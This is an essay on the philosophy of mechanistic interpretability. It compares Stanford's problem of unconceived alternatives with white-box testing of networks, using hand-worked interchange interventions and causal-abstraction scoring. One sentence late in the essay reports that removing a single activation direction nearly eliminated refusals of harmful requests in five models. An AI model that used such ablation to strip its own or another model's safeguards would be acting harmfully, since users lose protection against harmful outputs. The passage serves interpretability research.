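# Does full access to a neural network remove the problem of unconceived alternatives?

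## Weights, activations and high-level explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that studies the inside of a trained neural network to find out how it works. An explanation in this field is usually a simple algorithm and a claim about where in the network it runs. Unlike most scientists, these researchers can see every number inside the thing they study, change any of those numbers and run it again. Philosophers of science use the term "problem of unconceived alternatives" for the worry that researchers may settle on the best explanation proposed so far when there is a better one nobody has thought of. It is not obvious whether complete access to a network prevents that mistake.

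### Inside a small network

A neural network is a chain of simple steps. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last layer's numbers give the output. Each position in a layer is a unit, or neuron, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. A typical unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations change with the input.

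Developers design the training process for a neural network but don't pick its weights. Training starts from random values and adjusts them until the outputs are right often enough. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms this process produces.

A standard test case is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have also used to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects a, b, c and d, and the correct output is the truth value of "(a equals b) equals (c equals d)". So the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does, and false if exactly one pair matches. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, wrote the weights of a network for this task by hand. A reduced version of their design fits on paper. Let each object be 1, 2 or 3, and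 let the first hidden layer have four units:

$$h_1=\max(0,a-b),\quad h_2=\max(0,b-a),\quad h_3=\max(0,c-d),\quad h_4=\max(0,d-c)$$

The second hidden layer has four more:

$$k_1=\max(0,h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4),\quad k_2=\max(0,h_3+h_4-h_1-h_2),\quad k_3=h_1+h_2,\quad k_4=h_3+h_4$$

A final unit computes $s=k_1+k_2-0.9k_3-0.9k_4$, and the output is "false" if $s$ is above zero and "true" otherwise. The output is correct for all 81 possible inputs.

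White-box access to this network means that anyone can read its 36 weights (12 are zero), record its activations, intervene on them, and repeat a run exactly. For example, the input (1, 1, 3, 2) produces activations of 0, 0, 1, 0 in the first hidden layer and $s=0.1$ at the end, so the network correctly answers "false". Intervening means overwriting an activation in the middle of a run and letting the later layers compute from the altered value. Runs can be repeated exactly because the same input and weights always produce the same activations.

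Larger networks offer the same access. According to the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, researchers commonly record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of stimuli, while neuroscientists can reach only some neurons and present a limited number of stimuli. The recordings contain no noise, and a researcher who forgot to measure something can return to the same, unchanged neurons. Because runs can be repeated exactly, researchers can also intervene on one activation while holding everything else fixed, so any difference in the output comes from that intervention.

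Intervening on a unit tests whether the network uses the information the unit carries, which recording its activation cannot do. Suppose the small network had a fifth unit in its first layer that also computed $\max(0,a-b)$ but whose outgoing weights were all zero. Its activation would reveal whether a is larger than b, so a recording would make it look relevant, but overwriting it would not change the network's output. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare evidence from recordings to words decoded from the ripples that block letters make when thrown into a pond. The ripples contain the information, but that is no reason to think the pond uses it.

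### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

Geiger and colleagues grant that the low-level causal facts about a network are, in an obvious sense, already known. The weights and the rules for combining them account for every output, but they don't give an understanding of the principles at work. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that one could in principle write out a language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but that this function would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context.

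A patient reader can see from the 36 hand-picked weights that $h_1+h_2$ is the distance between a and b. But when the same kind of network learns the equality task from examples, its weights have no such clear pattern, and Geiger and colleagues report that looking at them gives no insight into whether the network implements the obvious algorithm.

Looking at its answers doesn't settle the matter either. A common motivation for the whole field, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note, is that many algorithms can solve one task, so success at the task leaves open how the network manages it. Here are two algorithms for the equality task:

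- **Both equalities.** Compute L, whether a equals b. Compute R, whether c equals d. Output whether L and R agree.
- **Left only.** Compute L. Then, in a single step from L, c and d, output whether L agrees with "c equals d".

The both-equalities and left-only algorithms give identical answers on every input, but only the both-equalities algorithm has a separate intermediate variable, R, that something inside the network should correspond to.

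To claim that a network runs one of these algorithms, one has to specify where in the network it runs. Otherwise, "this network computes both equalities" is hardly a claim about the network's internals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) split an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", a mapping from the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. For the small network, a natural mapping makes L true if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both zero and false if either is positive, and sets R from $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way.

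### One interchange intervention by hand

The usual way to test such a pair is the interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source, copies the activations that supposedly hold one variable, and pastes them into a run on the base. The experimenter then checks whether the network's output matches the prediction, which is the algorithm's output after the same swap.

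Take (1, 1, 3, 2) as the base and (2, 1, 3, 3) as the source, and swap L. In the base, L is true and R is false. In the source, L is false. The both-equalities algorithm with the source's L and the base's R therefore has two false values, which agree, so it predicts that the output will flip from "false" to "true". On the network's side, the swap copies $h_1$ and $h_2$:

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ | $k_4$ | $s$ | Output |
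|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 3, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | false |
| Source (2, 1, 3, 3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | false |
| Base with $h_1$, $h_2$ from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.8 | true |

The output flips, as predicted. Both ordinary runs end in "false", so neither input alone produces the "true" in the last row.

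If we keep the same algorithm but map L to $h_1$ and $h_3$, copying those two activations from the source gives a first layer of 1, 0, 0, 0. This leads to $s=0.1$ and "false" instead of the predicted "true". A correct algorithm with a wrong mapping therefore fails the test, and an experimenter can't tell from the failure alone whether the algorithm or the mapping is wrong.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The 81 possible bases and 81 possible sources give 6,561 ways to swap L. Under the original mapping, the outputs match in all of them, so the accuracy is 100%. The left-only algorithm also scores 100%, because it has the same L and gives the same outputs when L is swapped. It is the both-equalities algorithm with R left out, and both are true descriptions of this network.

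A third algorithm, which explains the network badly, stores only the first object, a, and leaves all the comparing to the last step. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ hold that object. With the same base and the source (1, 2, 3, 3), the first object is 1 in both inputs, so the algorithm predicts that the output will stay "false". In the network, the swap makes the first layer 0, 1, 1, 0 and the output "true". Over all 6,561 swaps, the algorithm's prediction matches the network's output in 3,645, or about 56%. This score should be compared with a baseline of roughly half, because the task has only two possible outputs and even a worthless explanation will agree with the network about that often.

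### Causal abstraction

Informally, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interfering with the algorithm and interfering with the network in the matching way have matching effects. The exact condition uses the mapping, written $\tau$, which turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. For every input $x$ and every intervention $I$ that the mapping covers,

$$\tau\big(N_{I}(x)\big)=A_{\tau(I)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

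where $N_I$ is the network under the intervention and $A_{\tau(I)}$ is the algorithm under the translated one. The left side says: intervene on the network, let it run, then translate the result. The right side says: translate first, then intervene on the algorithm and let that run. Mathematicians say that the two operations commute when the order makes no difference.

In the worked example, intervening first gives a first layer of 1, 0, 1, 0 and a negative $s$, which translates to "L false, R false, output true". Translating first turns the intervention into "set L to false". The algorithm then runs on (1, 1, 3, 2) with that setting, computes R as false and outputs true, so both routes give the same state.

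The condition does not cover every conceivable intervention. No input makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ both 5, because a − b and b − a are never both positive, and the mapping assigns no meaning to such a state. Geiger and colleagues test only activations that some input produces. For their handwritten network with three kinds of object, that leaves 6,561 single swaps for each variable and 531,441 double swaps, and they supply code that verifies the condition. The accuracy score is a looser measure because it depends only on the final output and gives partial credit.

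### Scores for a trained network

The mapping is harder in trained networks because two variables can be spread across the same units, so copying whole units can't move one without the other. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, dealt with this by rotating a layer's activations into new coordinates, swapping values there and rotating back. Their method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts only the rotation, so that the swaps have the predicted effects as often as possible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the general term "alignment map" for such a translation. The map has to be invertible so that the altered coordinates can be converted back into activations the network can use.

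Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the equality task until it made no mistakes, then scored candidate algorithms against it. With 16 units per layer and eight coordinates for each variable, the best of three searches gave these accuracies:

| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

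The first-object algorithm stays near the floor in every layer. The gap between "both equalities" and "left only" is harder to interpret and probably shouldn't be given much weight, because the two reached 0.99 in the first layer with 32 units per layer and 16 coordinates for each variable.

The same experiment included a baseline search that considered only groups of whole units, as earlier methods had. The best first-layer score it found for both equalities was 0.60. Someone with only those methods could reasonably have concluded that the network does not compute the two equalities. They would have had access to every weight and activation and could have made any swap, but they would have lacked the idea of looking in rotated coordinates.

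Each of these scores is also for an algorithm that somebody wrote down before testing it. Méloux and colleagues write that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test, and that earlier work proposed a few candidates by hand. Suppose researchers know every weight of a network, can record every activation and can repeat any intervention as often as they like. Suppose also that one algorithm, with its mapping, has passed every test they have run. With all the low-level facts available, can the right high-level explanation still be one that nobody has thought of?

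## The problem of unconceived alternatives

Philosophers have long worried about explanations that nobody has thought of. John Stuart Mill wrote in *A System of Logic* that two conflicting hypotheses can sometimes both account for the known facts, and that there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". The French physicist Pierre Duhem made a similar point about a famous experiment that physicists had treated as a choice between two theories of light, one on which it is a stream of particles and one on which it is a wave in a medium. Duhem pointed out that two theories in physics can both be false, unlike two contradictory theorems in geometry, one of which must be true. Both passages appear in P. Kyle Stanford's entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Stanford had earlier developed the worry into a systematic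 argument in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), where he called it the problem of unconceived alternatives.

### Stanford's argument

Stanford's target is scientific realism, which he defines as the view that the central claims of our best scientific theories are at least probably or approximately true. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, reconstructs the argument in detail. It comes down to three premises:

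1. Scientists often accept fundamental theories by eliminative inference. They take the theories anyone has proposed, rule out all but one, and accept the one that is left.
2. This is reliable only if the true theory was among those proposed, or at least if scientists can be reasonably sure that they considered all the plausible ones.
3. Scientists in the past repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals that the evidence of their day supported just as well.

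If all three are true, scientists today are probably missing serious rivals too. Stanford concludes that we should keep using our fundamental theories without literally believing them. He mostly means theories about things remote from human perception, such as very small particles or very slow processes.

Frost-Arnold, in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, writes out the form of the inference:

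$$H_1\lor H_2\lor\dots\lor H_n;\qquad \neg H_2,\ \dots,\ \neg H_n;\qquad \text{therefore } H_1$$

The opening clause means that at least one hypothesis on the list is true. Even if experimenters are right to reject $H_2$ through $H_n$, $H_1$ can still be false if the true hypothesis was never on the list. For example, general relativity can explain all the data Newton had, but nobody proposed it until the twentieth century.

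Stanford counts only scientifically serious alternatives as rivals. The idea that a powerful demon fakes all the evidence is an alternative to any theory, but it casts doubt on every belief, so it is no special problem for science. Stanford's historical examples help him avoid a dispute about which rivals are serious, because later scientists accepted the theories that earlier ones had missed.

### The best of a bad lot

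Bas van Fraassen had already made the logical point in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), with what is called the argument from the bad lot. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, break inference to the best explanation into three steps: scientists come up with some hypotheses, rank them by how well they explain the evidence, and infer that the top one is probably true. The ranking may be sound, but it can't show that any of the hypotheses were good, so the top one may just be the best of a bad lot.

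Peter Lipton replied in *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993) that van Fraassen can't grant that scientists rank hypotheses reliably and also deny that they have any reason to think the truth is on their list. To rank hypotheses reliably, scientists need mostly true background theories, for instance about how their instruments work. They chose those theories by ranking hypotheses too, so if their ranking is reliable now, their earlier lists must often have contained something close to the truth.

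Lipton's reply is a good answer to someone who thinks scientists never have the true theory on their lists, but it is less reassuring about any particular list. For example, a biologist can have excellent background theories about microscopes and cells and still have no correct idea about heredity.

Van Fraassen's argument also doesn't show how often the available theories are a bad lot. Many philosophers won't suspend belief in a theory just because a better one might exist. Philip Kitcher replied "give us a rival explanation", after which we can judge whether it is a threat. Stanford agrees that the bare possibility of a rival is no reason for doubt, so he needs evidence that scientists do miss serious rivals.

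### Darwin, Galton and Weismann on heredity

Stanford looked for that evidence in biology because he expected it to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. His main cases are the theories of heredity that Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann proposed in the nineteenth century.

Darwin's "provisional hypothesis of pangenesis" held that every cell in the body sheds tiny particles, which he called gemmules. In his account, the gemmules circulate through the body, multiply by dividing and collect in the reproductive cells. Offspring receive dormant gemmules, which direct growth if they become active.

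Novick and Scholl explain that pangenesis accounted for the facts about heredity that Darwin thought most important. In this theory, children resemble their parents because they grow from their parents' gemmules, and they can inherit changes that a parent acquired during life because the altered parts of the body shed gemmules too. Some animals can regrow a lost limb because gemmules gather at the wound, and an ancestor's trait can reappear after several generations because gemmules can stay dormant that long.

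In Darwin's theory of pangenesis, features of the parent's body cause the matching features in the child, and gemmules carry the influence. Darwin didn't consider that parent and child might instead resemble each other because both developed from the same hereditary material. On that alternative, a mother's nose and her daughter's have a common cause, and the mother's nose plays no part in producing her daughter's. This is roughly how modern genetics explains the resemblance. Someone who knew only that mothers and daughters tend to have similar noses couldn't have told which account was right.

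Darwin was careful about pangenesis in public, but in February 1868 he wrote to his friend Joseph Hooker that if the theory was stillborn, it would some day reappear under another name. When Galton later presented a common-cause theory, Darwin did not recognize it as a serious alternative.

Galton assumed that each unit of hereditary information expresses itself automatically, and that the hereditary material grows into the organs. He never considered that a unit's effect might depend on the other units around it, or that the material might encode an organ without turning into one. Weismann thought the hereditary material splits up as the body develops, so that different kinds of cell end up with different parts of it. He didn't conceive of a process that would leave a full copy in each kind of cell. Biologists later accepted all the possibilities these three had missed.

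### Other gaps between evidence and theory

Philosophers use "underdetermination" for several situations in which the evidence leaves a choice open, and most of them don't involve failing to think of an alternative.

Suppose someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, and bought some of both. Four baskets fit that total. This is a simple shortage of data, because anyone can list all four baskets, and with one more fact, such as the number of oranges, we can tell which one is right.

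Scientists may also be unsure which of several known explanations is correct. If children who play violent video games are more aggressive, the games might make them aggressive, aggressive children might prefer such games, or bullying might lead to both. Researchers who have thought of these explanations can look for evidence that distinguishes between them. They can also choose wrongly. Frost-Arnold shows this with cases in which scientists knew of the better theory and rejected it, so a longer list of hypotheses wouldn't have helped them. Ptolemy considered the idea that the Earth rotates and argued against it. Many eighteenth-century researchers knew the theory that heat is the motion of small particles but thought heat was a substance, partly because heat can cross a vacuum and it seemed that moving particles could not pass their motion through one.

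No possible evidence could decide between some rival theories. In Newton's physics, everything we observe would be the same whether the universe as a whole was at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Stanford thinks such examples are only a minor problem, because a physicist can drop the claim about the universe's velocity and keep the rest of the theory.

Duhem also described a different difficulty, which philosophers now call holist underdetermination. A prediction depends on many assumptions, so when it fails, the experiment doesn't show which of them is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they again postulated an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. There was no such planet,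 and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until general relativity.

Evidence that would decide between a current theory and an unconceived alternative may be easy to obtain, but nobody knows to look for it because nobody has thought of the theory that makes it relevant. Stanford calls this predicament "recurrent, transient underdetermination". It is transient because new evidence can eventually favour one theory over the other, and recurrent because he expects the favoured theory to have unconceived rivals too.

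### How much science depends on elimination

Stanford says that scientists use eliminative inference often, and perhaps typically. Novick and Scholl think this is wrong about biology, and they begin with Stanford's own example, Darwin's theory of pangenesis. Darwin may have believed the theory, but the wider community of biologists did not. George Henry Lewes granted that it brought more facts together than any earlier attempt, but objected that there was no evidence for gemmules, the particles it proposed. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino made the same objection. He also found it absurd to argue, as Darwin did, that lifeless particles could multiply because living bacteria can.

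Novick and Scholl argue that these critics were applying an old standard, the *vera causa* or "true cause" ideal. Under this standard, scientists should show that a cause exists and can produce effects of a given kind before using it to explain such an effect. Their evidence for this has to be independent of how much the cause would explain if it existed.

Calvin Bridges's work on chromosomes, from 1913 to 1916, is one of their examples. When he crossed white-eyed female flies with red-eyed males, nearly all the daughters had red eyes and nearly all the sons had white eyes. To explain the exceptions, Bridges suggested that a mother's two X chromosomes sometimes fail to separate, so that an egg gets both or neither. Under the microscope, the white-eyed daughters did have two X chromosomes and a Y. The exceptional flies had the same parents as their normal siblings, and the relevant difference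 was which parent their X chromosomes came from. This made it hard to attribute the difference in eye colour to anything else in the cell, even without a list of what else the cell contained.

This kind of evidence doesn't rule out every alternative. In 1944, Oswald Avery's group reported that DNA from one form of a pneumonia bacterium could give a harmless form a capsule, which its descendants inherited. Sceptics suspected that traces of protein in the extract were responsible. The group showed that an enzyme known to destroy DNA but not protein removed the effect, and later extracts contained at most 0.02% protein. At a symposium in 1954, a participant named Cooper suggested that the protein might still be causing the change, with the DNA only protecting it.

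Novick and Scholl accept that such alternatives remain but find them much less worrying. An unknown cause would have to be present wherever the DNA is, and biologists know how to look for contaminants. The extract would also still transform bacteria even if nobody had yet conceived of the right mechanism.

I think Novick and Scholl are right about this, but the conclusion is quite modest. These experiments can establish, without a complete list of theories, that changing one thing changes another. A theory of how the change happens may still depend on eliminating the alternatives, and that theory is usually more interesting.

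### Whether the history supports the induction

Most of the criticism of Stanford concerns his step from past failures to present ones. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber both object that he draws a conclusion about science as a whole from evidence about individual scientists. Darwin, Galton and Weismann worked within a period of about 25 years, in a much smaller scientific community than today's. Other scientists thought of the alternatives they had missed fairly soon afterwards. More people with more time might find most of the serious rivals, even if each person is bad at finding them.

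Stanford answers that the space of serious theories may have no clear boundary, in which case no finite search would give us much confidence that we had covered it. Ruhmkorff points out that the historical cases support the claim that a typical scientist will miss a serious rival if there is one, but don't show that the space lacks a clear boundary. Nor do they show how many rivals exist, just as being bad at spotting tigers isn't evidence that there are always tigers around.

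Stanford's choice of cases makes the problem worse. He studied a series of theories about the same subject, so at most one of them could be right by today's standards, and the others were bound to look like failures. Ruhmkorff also notes that we would expect the same history if each field had only a few plausible theories. Scientists would work through them one at a time, usually accepting each before anyone had thought of the next. But in that case each rejection would leave fewer wrong theories to try, so the long record of failure would be a reason for optimism about current theories.

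So the record of past failures doesn't support Stanford's conclusion without further reason to think there are many plausible theories. It doesn't show that realists are right either. Ruhmkorff says anyone who fully believes a theory because its rivals have failed still needs a reason to think there are no serious rivals left, and he doesn't think realists have given one.

Other critics question how similar the old cases are to current science. Votsis, in a review of Stanford's book, calls the sample too small and says that the three theories of heredity mainly offered explanations and had little success at prediction. Their failure may tell us little about theories that predict measurements to many decimal places. Michael Devitt argues that scientific methods have improved, so past failures are a weaker guide to the present. Stanford's argument is about the limits of theorists' minds, which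 presumably haven't changed since Darwin's day, but better methods might make up for some of those limits.

Anjan Chakravartty argues that it matters little whether anyone had conceived of a theory's successor, as long as the parts of the old theory that deserved belief survive in the new one. Stanford thinks this argument would gain realists little even if it succeeded. We can see in hindsight which parts of pangenesis were worth keeping, but a realist needs a way to pick out the trustworthy parts of a theory before its successor arrives. According to Ruhmkorff, Stanford thinks no realist has provided one.

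### When an unsuccessful search is evidence

If many capable people look for an alternative to a theory and none of them finds one, that seems to count for something. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, examine when it does. Let T mean that the theory is correct and F that scientists have found no alternative. Under certain conditions,

$$P(T\mid F)>P(T)$$

so the failure to find an alternative makes the theory more probable. The main conditions are that a theory with fewer serious rivals is more likely to be correct, that a search is more likely to fail when there are fewer rivals to find, and that the failed search bears on the theory only through what it tells us about the number of rivals. The original proof also assumed that the number of rivals is independent of how complex the scientific problem is. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014)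 gives a more general proof without that assumption.

Some made-up numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have few rivals or many. It has an 80% chance of being correct if there are few and a 20% chance if there are many, which gives it a 50% chance overall. A search finds nothing 90% of the time when there are few rivals and 10% of the time when there are many. If the search finds nothing, the chance that there are few rivals becomes

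$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1}=0.9$$

and the chance that the theory is correct rises to $0.9\times 0.8+0.1\times 0.2=0.74$, or 74%.

If the problem is instead so hard that the search finds nothing 80% of the time even when there are many rivals, the same unsuccessful search raises the theory's chances only from 50% to about 52%. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger acknowledge in a summary of their paper that the argument by itself doesn't establish how much a theory gains, and that the gain may be negligible.

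I think Stanford's cases matter most here because they are evidence about how often scientists miss alternatives that exist. If Darwin could overlook the common-cause alternative even after Galton had presented a version of it, then his failure to think of an alternative was very weak evidence for pangenesis. A search by a large community over many decades might deserve more weight, but someone would have to show that it does.

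The result also depends on how many rivals one expected before the search. If the search is good but we start with only a 1% chance that there are few rivals, the theory's probability rises from about 21% to 25%. Tushar Menon has argued that the no-alternatives argument is significant only if one chooses these starting probabilities in an implausible way. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary values are reasonable in a successful research field. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, makes the more basic objection that the proof can't persuade an empiricist who doesn't already accept that something other than empirical evidence can confirm a theory.

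### What Stanford exempts

Stanford doesn't think the problem affects every belief. In ordinary life people can often list the relevant possibilities well enough for elimination to work. He also believes that microscopic organisms exist, because the evidence for them isn't purely eliminative.

Stanford's most detailed exemption is for the claim that fossils are the remains of living things. In *Getting Real* (2008), he says this claim was vulnerable to unconceived alternatives for most of its history but no longer is. People used to accept it because it seemed to best explain why some stones look like shells and bones. Now, he argues, it rests mainly on projective evidence, in which scientists extend a pattern from observed cases to similar unobserved ones. For fossils, this roughly means inferring what happened to dead organisms long ago from what happens to dead organisms where people can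 study the process. In *Damn the Consequences*, he argues that standard accounts of scientific confirmation miss what is distinctive about this kind of support.

Projection also has a version of this problem. Before 1911, physicists inferred from the temperatures they had measured that electrical resistance follows the same smooth law at all lower temperatures. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes then discovered that the resistance of mercury drops rapidly towards zero below a critical temperature. Frost-Arnold uses cases like this to argue that scientists can also fail to conceive of ways their sample is unrepresentative. *Kon-Tiki Experiments*, a paper on experiments that test whether a cause can produce a certain effect, likewise argues that projective inference gives the historical sciences no special protection from the problem.

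These objections seem strong enough to rule out a blanket exemption for projective evidence. The fossil claim may still be safe, but that depends on how similar the observed cases are to the ancient ones, which scientists have to check case by case.

### Three ways to escape the problem

Stanford's argument needs a theory that scientists accepted by elimination, from an incomplete list, after a search that can't be trusted to find what is missing. An inference can therefore escape in any of three ways:

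- **The hypothesis space is exhausted.** Someone has shown that the list contains every possibility, as with the four baskets of fruit. It isn't enough that nobody can think of another one. There has to be an argument that any further candidate is impossible or just restates one already on the list, and that argument is only as good as its assumptions about what counts as a candidate.
- **The evidence supports the claim without eliminating rivals.** Bridges's flies are the best example here, since the comparison between siblings linked a difference in chromosomes to a difference in eye colour. The protection covers only the claim that the experiment directly supports, and confounders or an unrepresentative sample can still undermine it.
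- **The search for rivals is reliable.** The list may be incomplete, but there is evidence that searches of this kind usually find a serious rival when one exists. The best evidence would be a record of how such searches did in cases where somebody already knew the right answer, including how often they missed it.

Researchers can test all three on neural networks, where they can intervene on any activation and sometimes build in the right answer before the search begins.

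## What full access can settle

In Stanford's cases, scientists could observe only part of what they were studying. Darwin had no way to detect gemmules, and astronomers could try to explain Mercury's orbit by supposing there was an unseen planet. Researchers with full access to a neural network can't suppose that it has an undetected neuron. This suggests an argument that full access removes the problem of unconceived alternatives, or at least makes it much less serious.

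### The argument from access

The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers already have the complete low-level causal description of the network, so a rival explanation can't involve a part or connection that they have missed.
2. They can test any claim about the network's internals that someone states precisely.
3. The tests are cheap, exact and repeatable.

If all three are true and the accepted explanation of some network is wrong, researchers can already get the evidence against it. The mistake lasts only until someone suggests a better explanation and tests it. The underdetermination Stanford describes was also transient, but it could last for decades. Someone who thought of a common-cause theory of heredity in 1868 would have had to wait until the 1910s for experiments like Bridges's.

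The interpretability researcher Chris Olah gave much of the argument for these premises in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Neuroscientists work hard to map which brain cells connect to which, and even a complete map wouldn't show how strong each connection is. Olah starts with the weights, and he thinks people who are willing to look can sometimes read algorithms directly off them. Different groups can also study the same neuron. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist usually loses access to a neuron before anyone else can check it. One group rewrote a large piece of a network from scratch and spliced it into the model, which is a demanding test of whether they had understood that piece.

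The premise about the low-level description is true, and the description rules out any explanation that is wrong about what the network contains or how its units are connected. The remaining explanations can still differ on what the units do together, as the both-equalities and first-object algorithms did. The argument therefore depends mostly on how well the tests can decide between such explanations.

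### Two systems that behave alike

The tests can settle a lot for some questions. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu et al., 2026) describes two systems, each built from four on/off units. In the first, a kind of loop, every unit reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. In the second, a chain, each unit after the first copies the one before it. All the units make occasional random errors. An experimenter sets unit 1 and reads an output unit two steps later.

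In the loop, the input reaches the output by three routes at once, and the influence of the other units' starting states cancels out. He and colleagues chose the error rates so that the output matches the input equally often in both systems, about 58% of the time. No number of these input-output trials can show which system the experimenter is testing.

Looking inside quickly distinguishes the chain from the loop. After one step, unit 2 depends only on unit 1 in the chain, but on units 1, 3 and 4 in the loop. If the loop is the true system, recording unit 2 alone gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the loop after about 17 trials, even with a sensor that misreads one trial in ten. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

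He and colleagues generalise this with a quantity they call $D^*$. Take a claim about how a system works, and consider all the mechanisms that would make the claim false. $D^*$ is the average amount of information that one trial gives for telling the real mechanism apart from the most similar of those, if the experimenter chooses the best mix of trials. When $D^*$ is zero, as it is for the input-output trials above, no amount of data can establish the claim. When it is positive, the experimenter can establish a true claim, but any procedure that is sure to do so eventually, and that accepts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$, needs on average at least

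$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. For example, suppose the claim is that a certain swap changes a network's output as predicted more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 94%. The nearest way for the claim to be false is a rate of exactly 90%, so

$$D^*=0.94\ln\frac{0.94}{0.90}+0.06\ln\frac{0.06}{0.10}\approx 0.0102$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the minimum is about 293 trials. If the true rate is only 91%, the minimum rises to about 5,200. In a trained network with these two success rates, the procedure that He and colleagues recommend needed a median of about 1,280 interventions at the first rate and 22,500 at 91%. Both are about four times the minimum, but a computer can easily run that many.

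Stanford's problem doesn't affect a claim of this kind, because every possible success rate lies between 0% and 100%, so the experimenter can't have overlooked one. The experimenter can measure how often a swap works without thinking of every algorithm the network might be running.

### Counting attention heads

He and colleagues then applied the method to language models. These models contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a prompt to later ones. One task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", where the answer is "Ann". The experimenters took two prompts with different correct names, swapped the outputs of a few heads at the end of the prompt, and checked whether the model now ranked the other prompt's name higher. They defined the circuit size as the smallest number of heads for which the swap works more than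 90% of the time.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads. Its circuit size is three, and the best set of three succeeds in 90.5% of trials. He and colleagues tested each head alone and all 10,296 pairs, and the best pair succeeded in only 46.6%. In each of five other models with the same architecture, which differ from one another only in the random numbers used in training, exactly one pair of heads is enough. All six models get between 98.9% and 99.8% of the prompts right, so this difference can't be detected from their accuracy.

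Those results came from tables computed in advance. For a more realistic test, the group took seven newer models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and searched each one for promising sets of heads. Before running the final interventions, they wrote down their claims and how many interventions they expected each to need. They tested 223 claims and confirmed 220, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the confirmed claims. The three unconfirmed claims all concerned a 98% threshold in the smallest model. The sets they tried most had success rates of about 98.04% to 98.10%, too close to the threshold to settle with 200,000 interventions per claim.

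This is good evidence that researchers can test precise claims about a network's internals with little effort. But the group had fixed the form of all 223 claims beforehand. Each claim was that swapping some set of attention heads, no larger than a given size, at the end of the prompt succeeds more often than a given threshold. Such a claim identifies the heads that make a difference but not the algorithm they carry out, so two researchers could accept all 220 results and still disagree about what the heads compute.

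The same is true of results showing that something is not enough. "No pair of heads suffices in GPT-2 small" covers every pair of heads, including pairs nobody had thought about, but it doesn't cover a variable spread over parts of twenty heads. An automatic search can find a good set of heads among the roughly $10^{26}$ possible sets in a large model, but only after someone has decided to look for sets of heads.

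He and colleagues can change the terms in which they state an explanation. In another experiment, they tested claims about directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of activations. Removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4% in five models. They could run this experiment because earlier researchers had suggested that refusal depends on a single direction. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a similar statistical method and says explicitly that the method evaluates a candidate explanation, together with its mapping, but does not construct one.

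### Inputs that nobody tried

Each run of a network is exactly repeatable, but a claim about how the network works usually covers many inputs, and nobody can try every input to a language model. The small equality network had 81 possible inputs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, or pieces of text, so there are roughly $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. As He and colleagues acknowledge, even someone who can see everything inside a model has to rely on a sample of prompts.

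Asiaee therefore treats every score as an average over a stated population of inputs and a stated population of interventions, so changing either one changes the claim. If each variable has a 10% chance of being included in a swap, most swaps involve few of the variables, and an explanation that does well on them may do badly when the chance is 50%. Estimating a score to within one percentage point with 95% confidence also takes many runs, about 18,400 by the simplest of Asiaee's formulas.

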